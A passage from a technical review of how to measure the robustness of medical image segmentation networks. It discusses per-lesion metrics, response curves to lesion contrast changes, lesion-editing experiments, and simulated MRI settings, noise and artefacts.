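The Dice score is calculated from voxel counts, so it depends mostly on large lesions. This is why missing the four small lesions in the earlier five-lesion example barely lowered the score.

*Every Component Counts*, by Jaus, Seibold and colleagues, introduced CC-Metrics, which gives every lesion equal weight. It divides the scan into one region per lesion by assigning each voxel to the nearest lesion in the expert's mask. It then computes the Dice score within each region and averages the results. The five-lesion example scores (1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.2. On a set of whole-body scans with an average of 10 metastases per patient, nnU-Net's ordinary Dice score was 67.5%, but its score under CC-Metrics was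 47.4%. On head and neck scans with an average of two lesions per patient, the two scores were nearly the same for the networks tested.

A false alarm lowers only the score of the nearest lesion, and doesn't change any score if the network has missed that lesion, so researchers should count false alarms separately.

Any count of lesions also depends on the minimum size set for a lesion. In *MIRTO* (2026), a study of abnormality detection on brain MRI, the share of lesions found varied about elevenfold with this minimum, only because it determined how many tiny fragments counted as lesions.

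### Volume and boundary errors

Volume is the better outcome when treatment depends on how much tissue is damaged. *USE-Evaluator* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 1 to 2 ml stroke, where the lesion's exact position in the mask is unlikely to change the decision to treat. If the mask of such a small lesion is slightly displaced, its Dice score may be low even though its volume is right. But volume error ignores position, so a mask of the right size on the wrong side of the brain would have an error of zero.

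Boundary distance matters more when a surgeon or a radiation beam has to stop at the lesion's edge. Surface Dice measures the share of the two masks' surfaces that lie within a set tolerance of each other. The tolerance can change the result greatly, and disagreement between experts is a sensible guide for setting it. For strokes on plain CT, Ostmeier and colleagues' nnU-Net had a median surface Dice of 0.61 at 2 mm and 0.86 at 5 mm. In the toy model, brightening a large lesion by 1 HU moved the mask's edge by about 3.5 voxels. With 1 mm voxels, that shift would give a surface Dice of 0 at 2 mm and 1 at 5 mm.

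Missed lesions need a separate scoring rule. When one mask is empty, the distance between the two masks is infinite, and software that drops infinite values from the average excludes the worst failures. Rangnekar and colleagues counted a tumour as missed if its Dice score was below 0.1 and usually assigned it a surface Dice of 0.1. When both masks are empty, the Dice score is undefined (0/0). Ostmeier and colleagues suggest judging lesions below about 1 ml only by whether the network reports a lesion.

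### Summarising the response curve

Let D_i(x) be the Dice score of case i after a change of size x, and L the lowest acceptable score. Four summaries describe N cases tested up to a change of X:

slope = [D_i(x + h) − D_i(x)] / h

area = (1/X) × ∫ D_i(x) dx, from 0 to X

failure shift = the smallest x for which D_i(x) < L

share failing at x = (number of cases with D_i(x) < L) / N.

For the toy detector, the slope between 1.5 and 2 HU is −0.73 per HU, but a test with a single step from 0 to 2 HU would give −0.35. The area up to 2 HU is 0.74, the same as for a network whose score falls in a straight line from 0.94 to 0.55 and so never drops below 0.5. With a limit of 0.5, the toy detector's failure shift is 1.7 HU, or 55% of the lesion's contrast.

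Testing in coarse steps leaves the intensity shift at which a network fails uncertain. In *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026), a brain tumour network scored 0.986 at the second of five noise levels, 0.486 at the third and 0.089 at the fifth. Its score fell below 0.5 somewhere between the second and third levels, and finer steps would be needed to find where. The same study gives roughly 0.75 to 0.86 as the score needed for planning radiotherapy, so a failure threshold of 0.5 would be too lenient for that use.

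Some cases never fail within the tested range, so their failure shift is known only to be larger than the largest shift tested. Leaving them out would make the network look more fragile than it is. Cases that are already below the limit before the edit should be counted separately.

For a group of cases, researchers can fit a smooth curve to the share that fail at each intensity change. *Liver Lesion Detection with Task-Specific Organ-Level Tube Current Modulation* (2026) uses this approach for lesion size and reports the sizes at which radiologists found 50% and 90% of lesions, with confidence intervals. For intensity, the change at which 10% of cases fail is more useful clinically than the change at which half do.

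Averages can hide such failures. If 100 cases each have a Dice score of 0.85 and 5 of them fall to 0, the mean falls only to 0.81 and the median doesn't change. A loss of 0.04 in every case would give the same mean, but might not affect any patient's treatment. *Exact Dice Degradation Envelopes for Label-Free Segmentation Update Selection* (2026) therefore reports the worst loss and the number of losses above 0.01 as well as the mean.

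Significance tests can also miss these failures. In *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (2026), 0.67% of abdominal CT slices scored below 0.5 before any alteration, and none of 10 alterations raised this share significantly. The study used McNemar's test, which compares the number of cases that newly fail with the number that recover. If no cases recover, the exact version of this test reaches the usual 5% level only with six or more new failures. The five lost cases above would give p = 0.06, even though they are compatible with a true failure rate of 2% to 11%.

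### Comparing with repeat readings by experts

An expert who outlines the same lesion twice won't draw exactly the same mask, so a small change in a network's mask may be no larger than ordinary human variation. In *Enhancing efficiency in paediatric brain tumour segmentation* (2025), two radiologists each outlined the same 20 children's tumours at different times, a suitable design for measuring this variation. If one expert's two masks agree with a Dice score of 0.80 and the network's masks before and after an intensity edit agree at 0.88, the edit changed the network's mask less than the expert's mask varied between sessions.

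However, human variation can be a lenient standard. In *AssemblyNet* (2019), an expert's masks of brain structures on two scans of the same person agreed at only 76.8%, while the automatic methods exceeded 90%. The standard also depends on whose work sets it. The scoring system in *3D Segmentation in the Clinic* (2026) gives about 75 points for human-level work, but for the liver, that level came from a medical student with no experience of the task.

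Average agreement can also hide large differences between cases. Elbatel and colleagues asked two radiologists to outline liver lesions in 16 cases. Their mean agreement was 0.742 on scans with the contrast agent and 0.574 without it, but in individual cases they either agreed almost perfectly or disagreed about whether there was a visible lesion. A network whose score fell to 0.574 in every case would match their average on scans without contrast but would not reproduce this split between cases. Complete disagreement is much rarer when lesions are easy to see. In *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (2025), the masks had no overlap in 23 of 2,394 photographs, or about 1%.

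It is better to compare how often the network misses a lesion that it found before the edit with how often an expert misses a lesion on a second reading of the original scan after marking it on the first. Experts should also read the edited scans, mixed with unedited ones so that they don't know which lesions have changed.

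## Experiments that change only the lesion

An ideal test would change the intensity of each real lesion in steps of 1 or 2 HU and plot a trained segmentation network's response curve. Few published studies come close. Most measure whether a network detects the lesion, which is easier than outlining it, or make one large change instead of many small ones. Moreau and colleagues used 2 HU edits to train networks, and Rangnekar and colleagues used rescaled tumours for the same purpose, so neither provides a response curve.

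### Artificial tumours in the liver

*Label-Free Liver Tumor Segmentation* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) came closest to the ideal test by inserting artificial tumours into CT scans. It tested three public networks that other groups had already trained on real liver tumours in CT scans: nnU-Net, UNet++ (a U-Net with denser skip connections) and Swin UNETR (a U-Net combined with a transformer). The artificial tumours varied in location, size, shape, mean intensity and texture. With five settings for each property, one scan could produce 25 test cases.

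Their generator chooses a place in the liver away from blood vessels, deforms an ellipsoid into a plausible tumour shape and fills it with random noise around a chosen mean intensity. It coarsens and blurs the noise to imitate the grain of a CT scan, then blends the tumour into the liver:

I′(x) = (1 − w(x)) × I(x) + w(x) × T(x).

Here T is the tumour's texture, and w tapers at the border as in the earlier formula. Changing only the mean of T therefore changes only the lesion, with a softened border.

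All three networks performed well when a tumour's shape, location or texture changed. They made more errors when a tumour was much smaller or larger than those in the training data, or had an unusual intensity. The result for texture fits the toy detector, which uses only the mean. But all the textures were smoothed random noise, so the test provides little evidence about patterns such as a dark core.

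The intensity result doesn't show that small changes cause sharp failures. The networks struggled at extreme intensities, and five settings are too few to tell a sudden drop from a steady decline. Hu and colleagues chart the scores without saying how steep the decline was. Still, intensities that are unusual for a network may be common in hospitals. Hu and colleagues cite measurements of the most common type of liver cancer at two times after contrast injection. The tumours were on average 26 HU brighter than the surrounding liver after 30 seconds and 11 HU darker after 60 to 70 seconds, so the timing of a scan can shift lesion contrast by 37 HU and reverse its sign.

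On real scans, networks trained on real tumours found 91.6% of tumours with a radius above 5 mm but only 52.0% of smaller ones. The sensitivity to size has two possible explanations. One is that a detector that averages voxels would do worse on small lesions because they contain fewer voxels. The other is that small tumours were rare in the training data. Adding artificial ones to the training set improved detection.

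### Fading real brain tumours

Arnold and colleagues edited real lesions and used finer steps. To predict how well a portable MRI scanner with a weak magnet would show brain disease, they blurred standard FLAIR scans and added noise to match the portable scanner's image quality. This simulation didn't model how a weaker magnet alters lesion contrast, so they also faded high-grade gliomas (aggressive brain tumours) to find out how much contrast would be needed to detect them.

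Arnold and colleagues measured tumour detection rather than mask overlap. A DenseNet-121 classifier judged whether each slice contained any tumour, without outlining it. They evaluated the classifier on 882 test slices using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a random tumour slice a higher score than a random tumour-free slice.

| Tumour contrast remaining | AUC | Change from previous step |
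|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.972 | – |
| 80% | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| 60% | 0.943 | −0.029 |
| 40% | 0.905 | −0.038 |
| 20% | 0.901 | −0.004 |
| 0% | 0.874 | −0.027 |

The classifier's performance declined gradually, with the first statistically significant drop at 60% of the original contrast. Even at zero contrast, the classifier kept 79% of its advantage over chance, since (0.874 − 0.5) / (0.972 − 0.5) = 0.79.

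Displaced anatomy is the main reason that Arnold and colleagues give for this. A large glioma pushes the brain's midline to one side and squeezes the fluid-filled ventricles. Like the swelling around a stroke, these distortions remain when the lesion's contrast is gone. Some patchiness also remained inside the tumours, although the analysis was meant to include only the more homogeneous half of the patients. (The methods section gives 130 patients for this test, but the caption to the results gives all 259.)

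Two other cues may have helped the classifiers. The tumour-free slices came from the same patients, above and below the tumour, so a slice's position in the head gave some information about whether it contained tumour. Arnold and colleagues also trained a new classifier at each contrast level, so each one could learn to recognise any traces left by the editing.

Without this retraining, a classifier that had only seen full-contrast tumours might have failed sooner. The AUC is also a lenient measure, because the network can classify a slice correctly by responding to only a small part of the tumour. In the toy model, reducing the remaining contrast from 60% to 40% lowers the share of the lesion found from 73% to 27% and the Dice score from 0.78 to 0.39. A classifier that needed only a few suspicious voxels could still flag most of those slices. The gradual AUC curve therefore can't show whether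 segmentation masks shrink gradually or abruptly.

### Simulated breast masses

*Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2023), a study from the US Food and Drug Administration, tested a fixed network on lesions of different density. The researchers built 1,200 digital breasts and placed a spiky mass in half of them. They set the mass's density at 1.0, 1.06 or 1.1 times that of glandular tissue, then simulated X-rays passing through the whole breast to produce a mammogram.

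In one test, a detection network was trained on masses with a density of 1.06 and a radius of 7 mm, then tested on masses of other densities and sizes. Its AUC rose as the masses became denser. Detection was usually worst in breasts with the most glandular tissue, where a mass differs least from its surroundings. Both results support the idea that contrast drives detection, but the study can't show the shape of the response because it used only three densities and 50 test images for each combination of settings. If half of those images contain a mass, an AUC of 0.85 has a margin of error of about ±0.11, which could easily hide a moderate drop between two densities.

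Sizikova and colleagues also found that networks trained on less dense masses generalised better to the other densities. In the toy model, a detector trained on faint lesions needs a lower cut-off, which may explain this result.

In *iTrialSpace*, Tushar, Momy and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of a virtual trial to address a problem with ordinary test sets, in which a lesion's size is mixed up with its location, the patient's anatomy and the scanner. If most small lung nodules in a dataset are in the upper lobes, for example, a low score for small nodules might reflect their location rather than their size. The system draws on profiles of 13,140 real nodules. A researcher specifies which properties should vary and which should stay fixed, and the system places a nodule mask at an anatomically suitable site in a real patient's CT scan. A generative network then synthesises a scan to match.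 Tushar and colleagues used the system to test vision-language models, so their scores don't measure segmentation performance, but the same design would suit a study of lesion contrast.

### Discs and shapes in healthy brains

More detailed intensity sweeps exist for anomaly detectors, which, unlike the networks discussed so far, are trained only on healthy scans. An anomaly detector reconstructs a new scan as it would look without disease, subtracts this reconstruction from the original and marks where the two differ most.

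Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, inserted a disc with a radius of 20 pixels into MRI slices of healthy brains. They varied the disc's intensity from 0 to 1, while the brain averaged 0.446. They first simulated a detector that removed the disc perfectly but slightly blurred the rest of the brain. Its accuracy was much lower when the disc's intensity was between 0.2 and 0.6, because the errors from blurring were then larger than the difference between disc and brain. Several trained networks showed a similar drop near 0.4. These networks generally did best on bright discs, which few healthy pixels resemble.

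Meissen and colleagues tested texture by shuffling the pixels inside the disc. The simulated detector found the shuffled area about as poorly as a uniform grey disc of average brain intensity. They concluded that texture is irrelevant to this kind of detector, which follows almost directly from its design because it compares intensities one pixel at a time. A U-Net can learn patterns, so it won't necessarily be insensitive to texture or detect areas of average brain intensity poorly.

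The width of the blind spot also depends on the detector. *Unsupervised Brain Anomaly Detection and Segmentation with Transformers* (Pinaya, Tudosiu and colleagues, 2021) added simple shapes to 100 small head CT images and varied their intensity in the same way. With the shapes at maximum or minimum intensity, its transformer-based method reached a Dice score of 0.895, against 0.533 for the best older method. As the shapes approached the average intensity of the tissue, the transformer's score dipped only over a narrow range, and it was more robust than the older methods. Where the transformer succeeded and the older methods failed on the same images, the information needed to detect the shapes was still present, so the older methods failed because they were fragile.

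Pinaya and colleagues used the best achievable Dice score, which they found by searching for the cut-off that scored highest on the test images. A hospital has to fix the cut-off in advance, so this kind of test would miss failures caused by a cut-off that is too high for faint lesions.

### Erasing a structure

Another experiment completely removed a structure's contrast and left every other voxel unchanged. *An Anatomy-guided 3D Segmentation Pipeline for Prostate Surgical Phantoms from CT Scans* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2026) studied phantoms, artificial hydrogel prostates used for surgical training. In 11 CT scans, the capsule, the wall around the prostate, was clearly visible. The researchers replaced its voxels with values matching the mean and noise of the nearby soft tissue, then tried to locate the now invisible wall.

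The median Dice score for the region inside the capsule was 0.829 (range 0.790 to 0.881). Median recall was 0.819 and precision was 0.883. On average, points on the true wall were 2.36 mm from the predicted surface, but points on the predicted surface were 7.91 mm from the true wall, because the prediction extended too far at both ends of the prostate.

These good scores come from prior knowledge of anatomy. The software follows fixed rules and is not a neural network. When the wall is invisible, it finds the air-filled channel through the middle of the prostate and uses it to position an average capsule shape. Chen and colleagues built that average from the same 11 scans, so scores on a new phantom may be lower. A capsule is also an easier target than a lesion, because it has roughly the same shape and position in every prostate, while a tumour can appear almost anywhere. The experiment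 shows how much knowledge of anatomy can compensate when intensity gives no information. It compared only full contrast with none, so it gives no response curve.

Its control is useful for any lesion-only test. The edit didn't touch the air in the central channel, so the software should have marked exactly the same channel before and after, and it did in all 11 scans. Researchers could run a similar check on a neural network by comparing its masks of structures far from the edited lesion. Those masks could change slightly even with a perfect edit, because altering the lesion changes the z-scored intensities across the whole scan.

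### Adding disease with a generative model

Generative models can add or remove disease without a formula for its intensity. For *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays. Diffusion models build images by removing noise step by step. A user describes the desired change in words and supplies two masks, one marking where the change should happen and the other marking what must stay the same. The model may adjust the remaining area slightly so that the edit blends in.

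They used it to add three abnormalities to X-rays of healthy lungs: oedema (excess fluid), consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air) and a pacemaker. Two U-Nets then outlined the lungs. One had trained on a small set of mostly healthy patients, the other on a large set with many abnormalities. The table gives their Dice scores.

| Test X-rays | Trained on mostly healthy lungs | Trained on varied lungs |
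|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.974 | 0.955 |
| Oedema added | 0.938 | 0.939 |
| Consolidation added | 0.859 | 0.881 |
| Pacemaker added | 0.850 | 0.873 |

These scores measure the lung mask, not a mask of the abnormality, but they show that changing the appearance of part of an organ can make a network leave some of that organ out of the mask. For example, the network trained on mostly healthy lungs traced around the pacemaker as if it lay outside the lung. That network scored higher than the other on unedited X-rays but lost more accuracy after every edit, so a high score on ordinary scans did not predict robustness.

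The average losses were moderate, between 0.02 and 0.12. Pérez-García and colleagues describe the size of an edit only in words, such as "moderate" oedema, so the losses can't be matched to a measured change in contrast. Consolidation can also hide the edge of the lung, so some of the loss may reflect missing information.

They also removed a lesion while keeping a sign of its treatment. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it with a chest drain. A classifier for pneumothorax was 93.3% accurate on ordinary test images. On 628 images from which the editing model had erased the pneumothorax but not the drain, its accuracy was 17.9%, because it had mostly learned to recognise drains. The accuracy of a second network, also trained to outline the pneumothorax, fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%. The original test set contained just 16 images with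 a drain and no pneumothorax, too few to measure this weakness well.

This result makes any response curve harder to interpret. If researchers had faded the pneumothorax gradually, the first classifier's answers might hardly have changed, and its flat curve would have looked like robustness. Arnold and colleagues' high AUC at zero contrast could also come from other cues, such as a displaced midline, although the tumour at least causes that displacement. Testing on scans with neither the lesion nor its side effects would show whether a flat curve reflects real skill.

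### Limits of lesion-only edits

The strength of these experiments is that the two versions of a scan differ only inside the lesion, so any difference between their masks must result from that edit. It is harder to establish whether a real change in the lesion would have had the same effect.

Borders are one source of doubt, because networks learn from how they look. In Hu and colleagues' training experiments, leaving out the blurring of tumour edges lowered the Dice score on real tumours from 0.551 to 0.503. Visual checks of realism can also mislead. Hu and colleagues showed real and artificial tumours to a medical professional with six years of experience, who called 15 of 20 real tumours artificial and 21 of 29 artificial ones real. They took this as evidence that the artificial tumours were realistic, but the professional was right in only 13 of 49 cases, and someone guessing would have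 been right in about half. The professional probably noticed a difference between the two kinds of tumour but misread what it meant, and a network could detect that difference too. A colleague with 15 years of experience judged 31 of 50 scans and was right about 71% of those 31.

Simulating the scanner avoids the artificial border that pasting a lesion into an image can leave. Sizikova and colleagues placed the mass in a digital breast before simulating the X-rays, so the same blur and noise affected the mass and the tissue next to it. This method requires a realistic model of the organ and a lot of computing, and it can test only the kinds of variation the model includes.

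Lesion-only edits also ignore linked changes in the surrounding tissue. A growing tumour displaces nearby tissue, which Hu and colleagues' generator can imitate by warping the liver around a large tumour. Fading an existing brain tumour leaves severe displacement with no visible cause, so a network that relies on displacement may seem more robust than it would be with a small, faint tumour. A different scanner setting would change healthy tissue as well as the lesion, so a lesion-only shift of 2 HU doesn't reproduce a scanner difference that changes lesion contrast by 2 HU.

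Generative editors have the reverse problem. They learn which features occur together, so they may change more than the user wants. LANCE, an earlier editing method without masks, tended to remove the chest drain along with the pneumothorax, and it also moved the borders of the lungs. When Pérez-García and colleagues used LANCE and RadEdit to add oedema to the same X-rays, the network trained on varied lungs scored at most 0.801 on LANCE's images and 0.939 on RadEdit's. A researcher who used only LANCE would have blamed the network for lower scores that arose because LANCE's edited images no longer fitted the expert's masks.

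Finally, an edit can produce an image unlike anything in the training data, and a network might fail for that reason, whatever the lesion's contrast. Pérez-García and colleagues checked for this with their second network, reasoning that poor edits should harm both networks about equally. Poor edits are therefore a less likely explanation for the gap between the networks, but they could still explain the losses that both shared. Sizikova and colleagues trained a network on 410 real mammograms and tested it on their simulated ones. Its scores were lower overall than those of networks trained on simulated images, but they still rose with the density of the mass, so the trend with contrast held even on unfamiliar images.

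## Experiments that change the whole image or simulate scanner settings

Tests that change the whole image are closer to hospital conditions than edits to the lesion alone. Their results range from almost no loss of accuracy to almost complete failure. Much of this variation depends on how much each test reduces lesion contrast or raises the noise around the lesion, and many studies measure neither.

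### Simulating MRI settings

Posselt and colleagues simulated different scanner settings for multiple sclerosis patients, starting from real FLAIR scans. They calculated how bright each tissue would be from the standard signal equation for this type of MRI:

s = ρ × [1 − 2 exp(−TI/T1) + exp(−(TR − TE_last)/T1)] × exp(−TE/T2).

Three of these quantities are properties of the tissue. ρ is its density of hydrogen nuclei, T1 describes how slowly its magnetisation recovers after a radio pulse, and T2 describes how slowly its signal fades. The rest are scanner settings. The inversion time (TI) is the wait after a pulse that flips the magnetisation, and radiographers choose it so that fluid in the brain gives almost no signal. The echo time (TE) is the wait before the scanner measures the signal. TR is the time between repetitions, and TE_last, the time of the last echo, is roughly twice TE.

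These settings can change how visible a lesion is. Posselt and colleagues measured an average T1 of 999 ms and T2 of 94 ms in healthy white matter. Suppose a hypothetical lesion has the same density ρ but illustrative values of 1,500 ms for T1 and 150 ms for T2. With TE at 140 ms and TI at 2,800 ms, the equation makes the lesion 37% brighter than white matter. With TE at 84 ms and TI at 2,200 ms, the lesion is 3% darker and almost disappears. The shorter TE gives white matter less time to fade relative to the lesion, and the shorter TI gives the lesion less time to recover. Posselt and colleagues also saw lesion contrast shrink at short TE and TI in their simulated images.

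The researchers used scans of 20 patients from Ljubljana, originally taken with an echo time (TE) of 140 ms and an inversion time (TI) of 2,800 ms. From each scan they generated 49 versions, combining seven TEs from 84 to 150 ms with seven TIs from 2,200 to 2,900 ms. They tested two networks they had developed on 99 scans from other datasets: nnU-Net and SegResNet, a similar network in which each block adds a correction to its own input. At the original settings, the mean lesion F1 score was 0.61 for nnU-Net and 0.44 for SegResNet.

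For each network, they fitted a quadratic surface to the mean scores. For nnU-Net, with times in milliseconds, it is

F1 = −2.95 + 0.0224 TE + 0.000942 TI − 0.0000648 TE² − 0.0000000759 TI² − 0.000000814 TE × TI.

The fit explains 98% of the variation in nnU-Net's mean scores (R² = 0.98) and 99% for SegResNet. (The general formula in the article has one more term, the square of TE × TI, but neither the article nor its preprint, *Simulation of acquisition shifts in T2 Flair MR images* (2023), lists a coefficient for it.)

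The table gives the scores calculated from these surfaces, next to the brightness of the illustrative lesion at the same settings.

| TE (ms) | TI (ms) | Illustrative lesion compared with white matter | nnU-Net F1 | SegResNet F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2,900 | 45% brighter | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 140 | 2,800 | 37% brighter | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 150 | 2,200 | 26% brighter | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 112 | 2,500 | 16% brighter | 0.40 | 0.30 |
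| 84 | 2,900 | 12% brighter | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 84 | 2,200 | 3% darker | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Both networks stop detecting most lesions as the contrast disappears. At the shortest TE and TI, the calculated scores are practically zero. The actual scores could be slightly higher or lower, since the surface for nnU-Net gives 0.64 instead of 0.61 even at the original settings.

Near the centre of the grid, at a TE of 112 ms and a TI of 2,500 ms, F1 scores decline gradually. Each 10 ms cut in TE lowers the F1 score by about 0.06 for nnU-Net and 0.04 for SegResNet. The first 10 ms cut would reduce the illustrative lesion's extra brightness from 16% to 12%. nnU-Net therefore loses a substantial share of its F1 score, about 15%, when the lesion loses more than a quarter of its contrast.

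TE and TI affect nnU-Net's calculated score about equally over the range of settings that hospitals use. With TI fixed at 2,500 ms, raising TE from its minimum to its maximum lifts the score from 0.18 to 0.53. With TE fixed at 112 ms, raising TI from its minimum to its maximum lifts it from 0.25 to 0.58. Posselt and colleagues conclude that TE matters more because its coefficients are larger. TE does have a larger effect per millisecond, but TI varies over a range about ten times as wide. A hospital that checked only whether its TE matched the training data could therefore miss an effect of similar size from TI.

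### What the smooth surface can hide

The surface shows averages over 20 patients, many with several lesions. As in the toy model, such averages can fall smoothly even if each lesion disappears abruptly at its own echo time. The echo times were also about 11 ms apart, so even a plot for a single lesion would show only roughly the echo time at which it disappears. The results rule out all lesions disappearing suddenly at the same setting, but they don't show how abruptly each one disappears.

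The near-zero scores at the shortest TE and TI don't prove that the networks are fragile either. If a real lesion behaves like the illustrative one, it has almost the same brightness as white matter at those settings, and an expert might not find it. Another possible cause, suggested by Posselt and colleagues, is that the networks never learned to recognise faint lesions, because lesions in the training scans generally stood out more than those in the short-TE simulations. Retraining on simulated low-contrast scans would help separate the two explanations. Posselt and colleagues propose training with their simulator but did not try it.

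It is also uncertain how realistic the simulated lesions are. To check the method, Posselt and colleagues scanned ten healthy volunteers at five combinations of TE and TI, used the scans at the central combination to simulate the other four, and compared the results with the real scans. The simulated signal was off by 12% to 19% in white matter and by 7% to 9% in grey matter. Because the volunteers had no lesions, the comparison could not test lesion contrast. A 19% error in white matter is larger than the entire difference in signal between the illustrative lesion and white matter at the centre of the grid, although errors that affect both alike would partly cancel.

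Posselt and colleagues also warn that 20 scans are too few for the absolute scores to represent patients in general. The corners of the grid combine the most extreme TE with the most extreme TI, which real protocols rarely do. How quickly scores change near the centre is therefore more relevant to hospitals than how far they fall in the corner.

Tests on the placenta suggest that networks segment poorly because of low contrast rather than a short echo time. *Contrast-Invariant Self-supervised Segmentation for Quantitative Placental MRI* (2025) compared networks at eight echo times. Contrast was lowest at the late echoes, where a U-Net and a similar network produced fragmented or blurred outlines. All the networks did well at the first three echoes. The placenta is a large organ, so these results don't show how often a network would miss a small lesion.

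### When training and test contrast differ

The networks in the FLAIR simulation were trained on one set of contrasts and tested on another. You and Reyes (2022), in *Influence of contrast and texture based image modifications*, systematically varied both the training and the test contrasts. They simulated 21,000 MRI scans by combining the anatomy of 500 real brains with 42 scanner protocols, then trained U-Nets to outline normal tissue (grey matter, white matter and the fluid around the brain) rather than lesions.

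They altered contrast with a curve that has an adjustable gain, G. For positive G, it maps an intensity u, as a fraction of the image's maximum, to

u′ = tanh(Gu/4) / tanh(G/4).

Negative values of G apply the inverse curve. The experiment used 41 settings, including no change, and tested all 1,681 combinations of training and test settings. At the strongest settings, a voxel at half the maximum intensity rises to 99% of the maximum (G = 20) or drops to 11% (G = −20).

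Without edits, the mean Dice score was 0.84 for white matter and 0.81 for grey matter. When You and Reyes strongly raised contrast in training and lowered it in testing, the score for white matter fell to almost zero. As the edits grew stronger, the networks first labelled white matter as grey matter, then labelled both tissues as fluid or background. Each tissue still had its usual shape and position, so the networks evidently relied heavily on absolute intensity. A network that learns to label a certain brightness as grey matter will confuse the two tissues if the test edit gives white matter that brightness.

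A network could confuse a lesion with healthy tissue in the same way, and anatomy would be less useful for correcting the mistake. But the near-zero scores come from very large edits in opposite directions, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a 2 HU change.

The best combination used different edits for the training and test images, rather than matching their contrast exactly, and raised the Dice score to 0.91 for white matter and 0.90 for grey matter. The size of the mismatch is therefore not enough to predict a network's accuracy, because an edit can also make tissues easier to separate.

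Texture had less influence than contrast. You and Reyes smoothed or sharpened the scans over a similarly wide range of settings, and the best combination improved segmentation by only 2% for white matter and 3% for grey matter, compared with 8% and 10% for contrast. Intensity also caused more errors than texture in the tests on artificial liver tumours. However, this result is weak evidence about lesions. You and Reyes made all the simulated scans from one digital model of a healthy brain, warped to fit the 500 anatomies, so the scans contained none of the textures that disease produces.

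Networks trained to segment simple shapes also depend on the intensities in their training images. In *Deep neural networks trained for segmentation are sensitive to brightness changes*, Zhu, Bashir and Mazurowski (2021) created sets of images in which the target's shape stayed the same but the brightness of the target and background varied. Networks trained on one set generalised poorly to others. Training on two sets together helped somewhat, but mostly for images that resembled one of the two. Zhang and Mazurowski later trained a network on images in which shape was the only useful cue, and it was much more robust to such changes. A network's sensitivity to brightness therefore depends partly on which other cues are present in its training images.

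### Noise, blur and artefacts

Many robustness studies apply a list of image defects at increasing strength instead of simulating scanner settings. Their results differ on which defects harm segmentation most.

In *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*, noise was the most harmful. Its brain tumour network's accuracy fell sharply between the second and third noise levels, as described earlier, the largest such drop in any of these whole-image tests. A strong contrast shift also pushed the network below the accuracy needed for planning radiotherapy. Blur, low resolution and image compression reduced accuracy more gradually. The paper attributes the difference to noise and intensity changes disrupting contrast cues, while blur preserves more of the tumour's overall structure.

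*Beyond Accuracy* (Kujur, 2026) found almost no effect from noise. It tested a UNet++ that outlines the nucleus and cytoplasm (the rest of the cell body) of white blood cells in microscope images, using 80 test images and five strengths of each image defect. The table shows the results at the strongest setting. Boundary Dice measures the overlap between the thin outlines of the two masks, so it is much lower than ordinary Dice even for good masks.

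| Change | Strongest setting | Dice score | Boundary Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.959 | 0.342 |
| Contrast | 1.75 times the original | 0.882 | 0.259 |
| Brightness | 1.6 times the original | 0.922 | 0.278 |
| Stain colour | Red and blue raised, green lowered | 0.942 | 0.256 |
| Gamma | Exponent of 0.5 | 0.943 | 0.271 |
| Noise | Standard deviation of 20 on a scale of 0 to 255 | 0.957 | 0.338 |
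| Blur | Radius of 2.25 pixels | 0.959 | 0.334 |

The Dice score fell faster as the contrast change grew, by 0.018 over the first three steps and by 0.060 over the last two. The toy detector's curve has a similar bend, but lost information is another possible cause here. An 8-bit image can't store values above 255, so multiplying brightness by 1.6 turns every value above 159 into pure white. A strong increase in contrast also cuts off the brightest and darkest values. Either change may remove part of the cell's edge from the image. Kujur's network was trained on images with random changes in brightness, contrast, blur and noise, so a network trained without them might do worse.

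Mielcarz and colleagues applied seven artefacts, each at five strengths, to MRI scans from 95 patients in Nigeria with brain tumours. They used TumorSynth, a program that outlines the tumour and 17 healthy structures, and compared its masks before and after each change. Ghosting, in which faint displaced copies of the head appear in the image, changed the masks most. The mean Dice score between the two masks was 0.79 at the mildest setting and 0.69 at the strongest. Noise had the second-largest effect, and gamma changes, blur and uneven brightness across the image had smaller ones.

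Gamma adjustment raises every intensity, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a fixed power. Unlike uniform scaling, this changes the relation between lesion and healthy tissue. With an exponent of 0.4, the strongest brightening that Mielcarz and colleagues used, a lesion at 0.6 in tissue at 0.5 moves to 0.82 in tissue at 0.76, so the contrast falls from 0.10 to 0.06. Normalisation may restore some of this contrast by stretching the intensity range. The small effect on TumorSynth is therefore mildly reassuring, but its developers built it to handle MRI of any contrast, and an ordinary network might be more affected.

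These scores measure consistency, not accuracy, and they average over all 18 labels. If an artefact erased the tumour from every mask but left the healthy structures unchanged, the average would fall only from 1 to 17/18, or 0.94, so a small drop could mean that the tumour was lost completely. Ghosting lowered the average to 0.69, which can't come from the tumour alone, so it must have changed the masks of healthy structures too. In the example images, the program also marked regions outside the head's main anatomy.

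The studies disagree about noise at least partly because they tested different strengths. The strongest noise in Kujur's microscope test was 20/255, or 8% of the intensity range. Noise in the MRI test ranged from 7% to 15%, so its mildest noise was nearly as strong as Kujur's strongest. Stained cells also stand out far more clearly than many lesions do. A ranking of defects therefore applies only to the strengths and targets that a study used.

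An artefact's effect also depends on the network. Mielcarz and colleagues measured how much each artefact changed the internal features of five other networks trained on large collections of scans. Ghosting, the worst artefact for TumorSynth, hardly changed the features of three of them. A hospital therefore can't assume that an artefact harmless to one program will be harmless to another.

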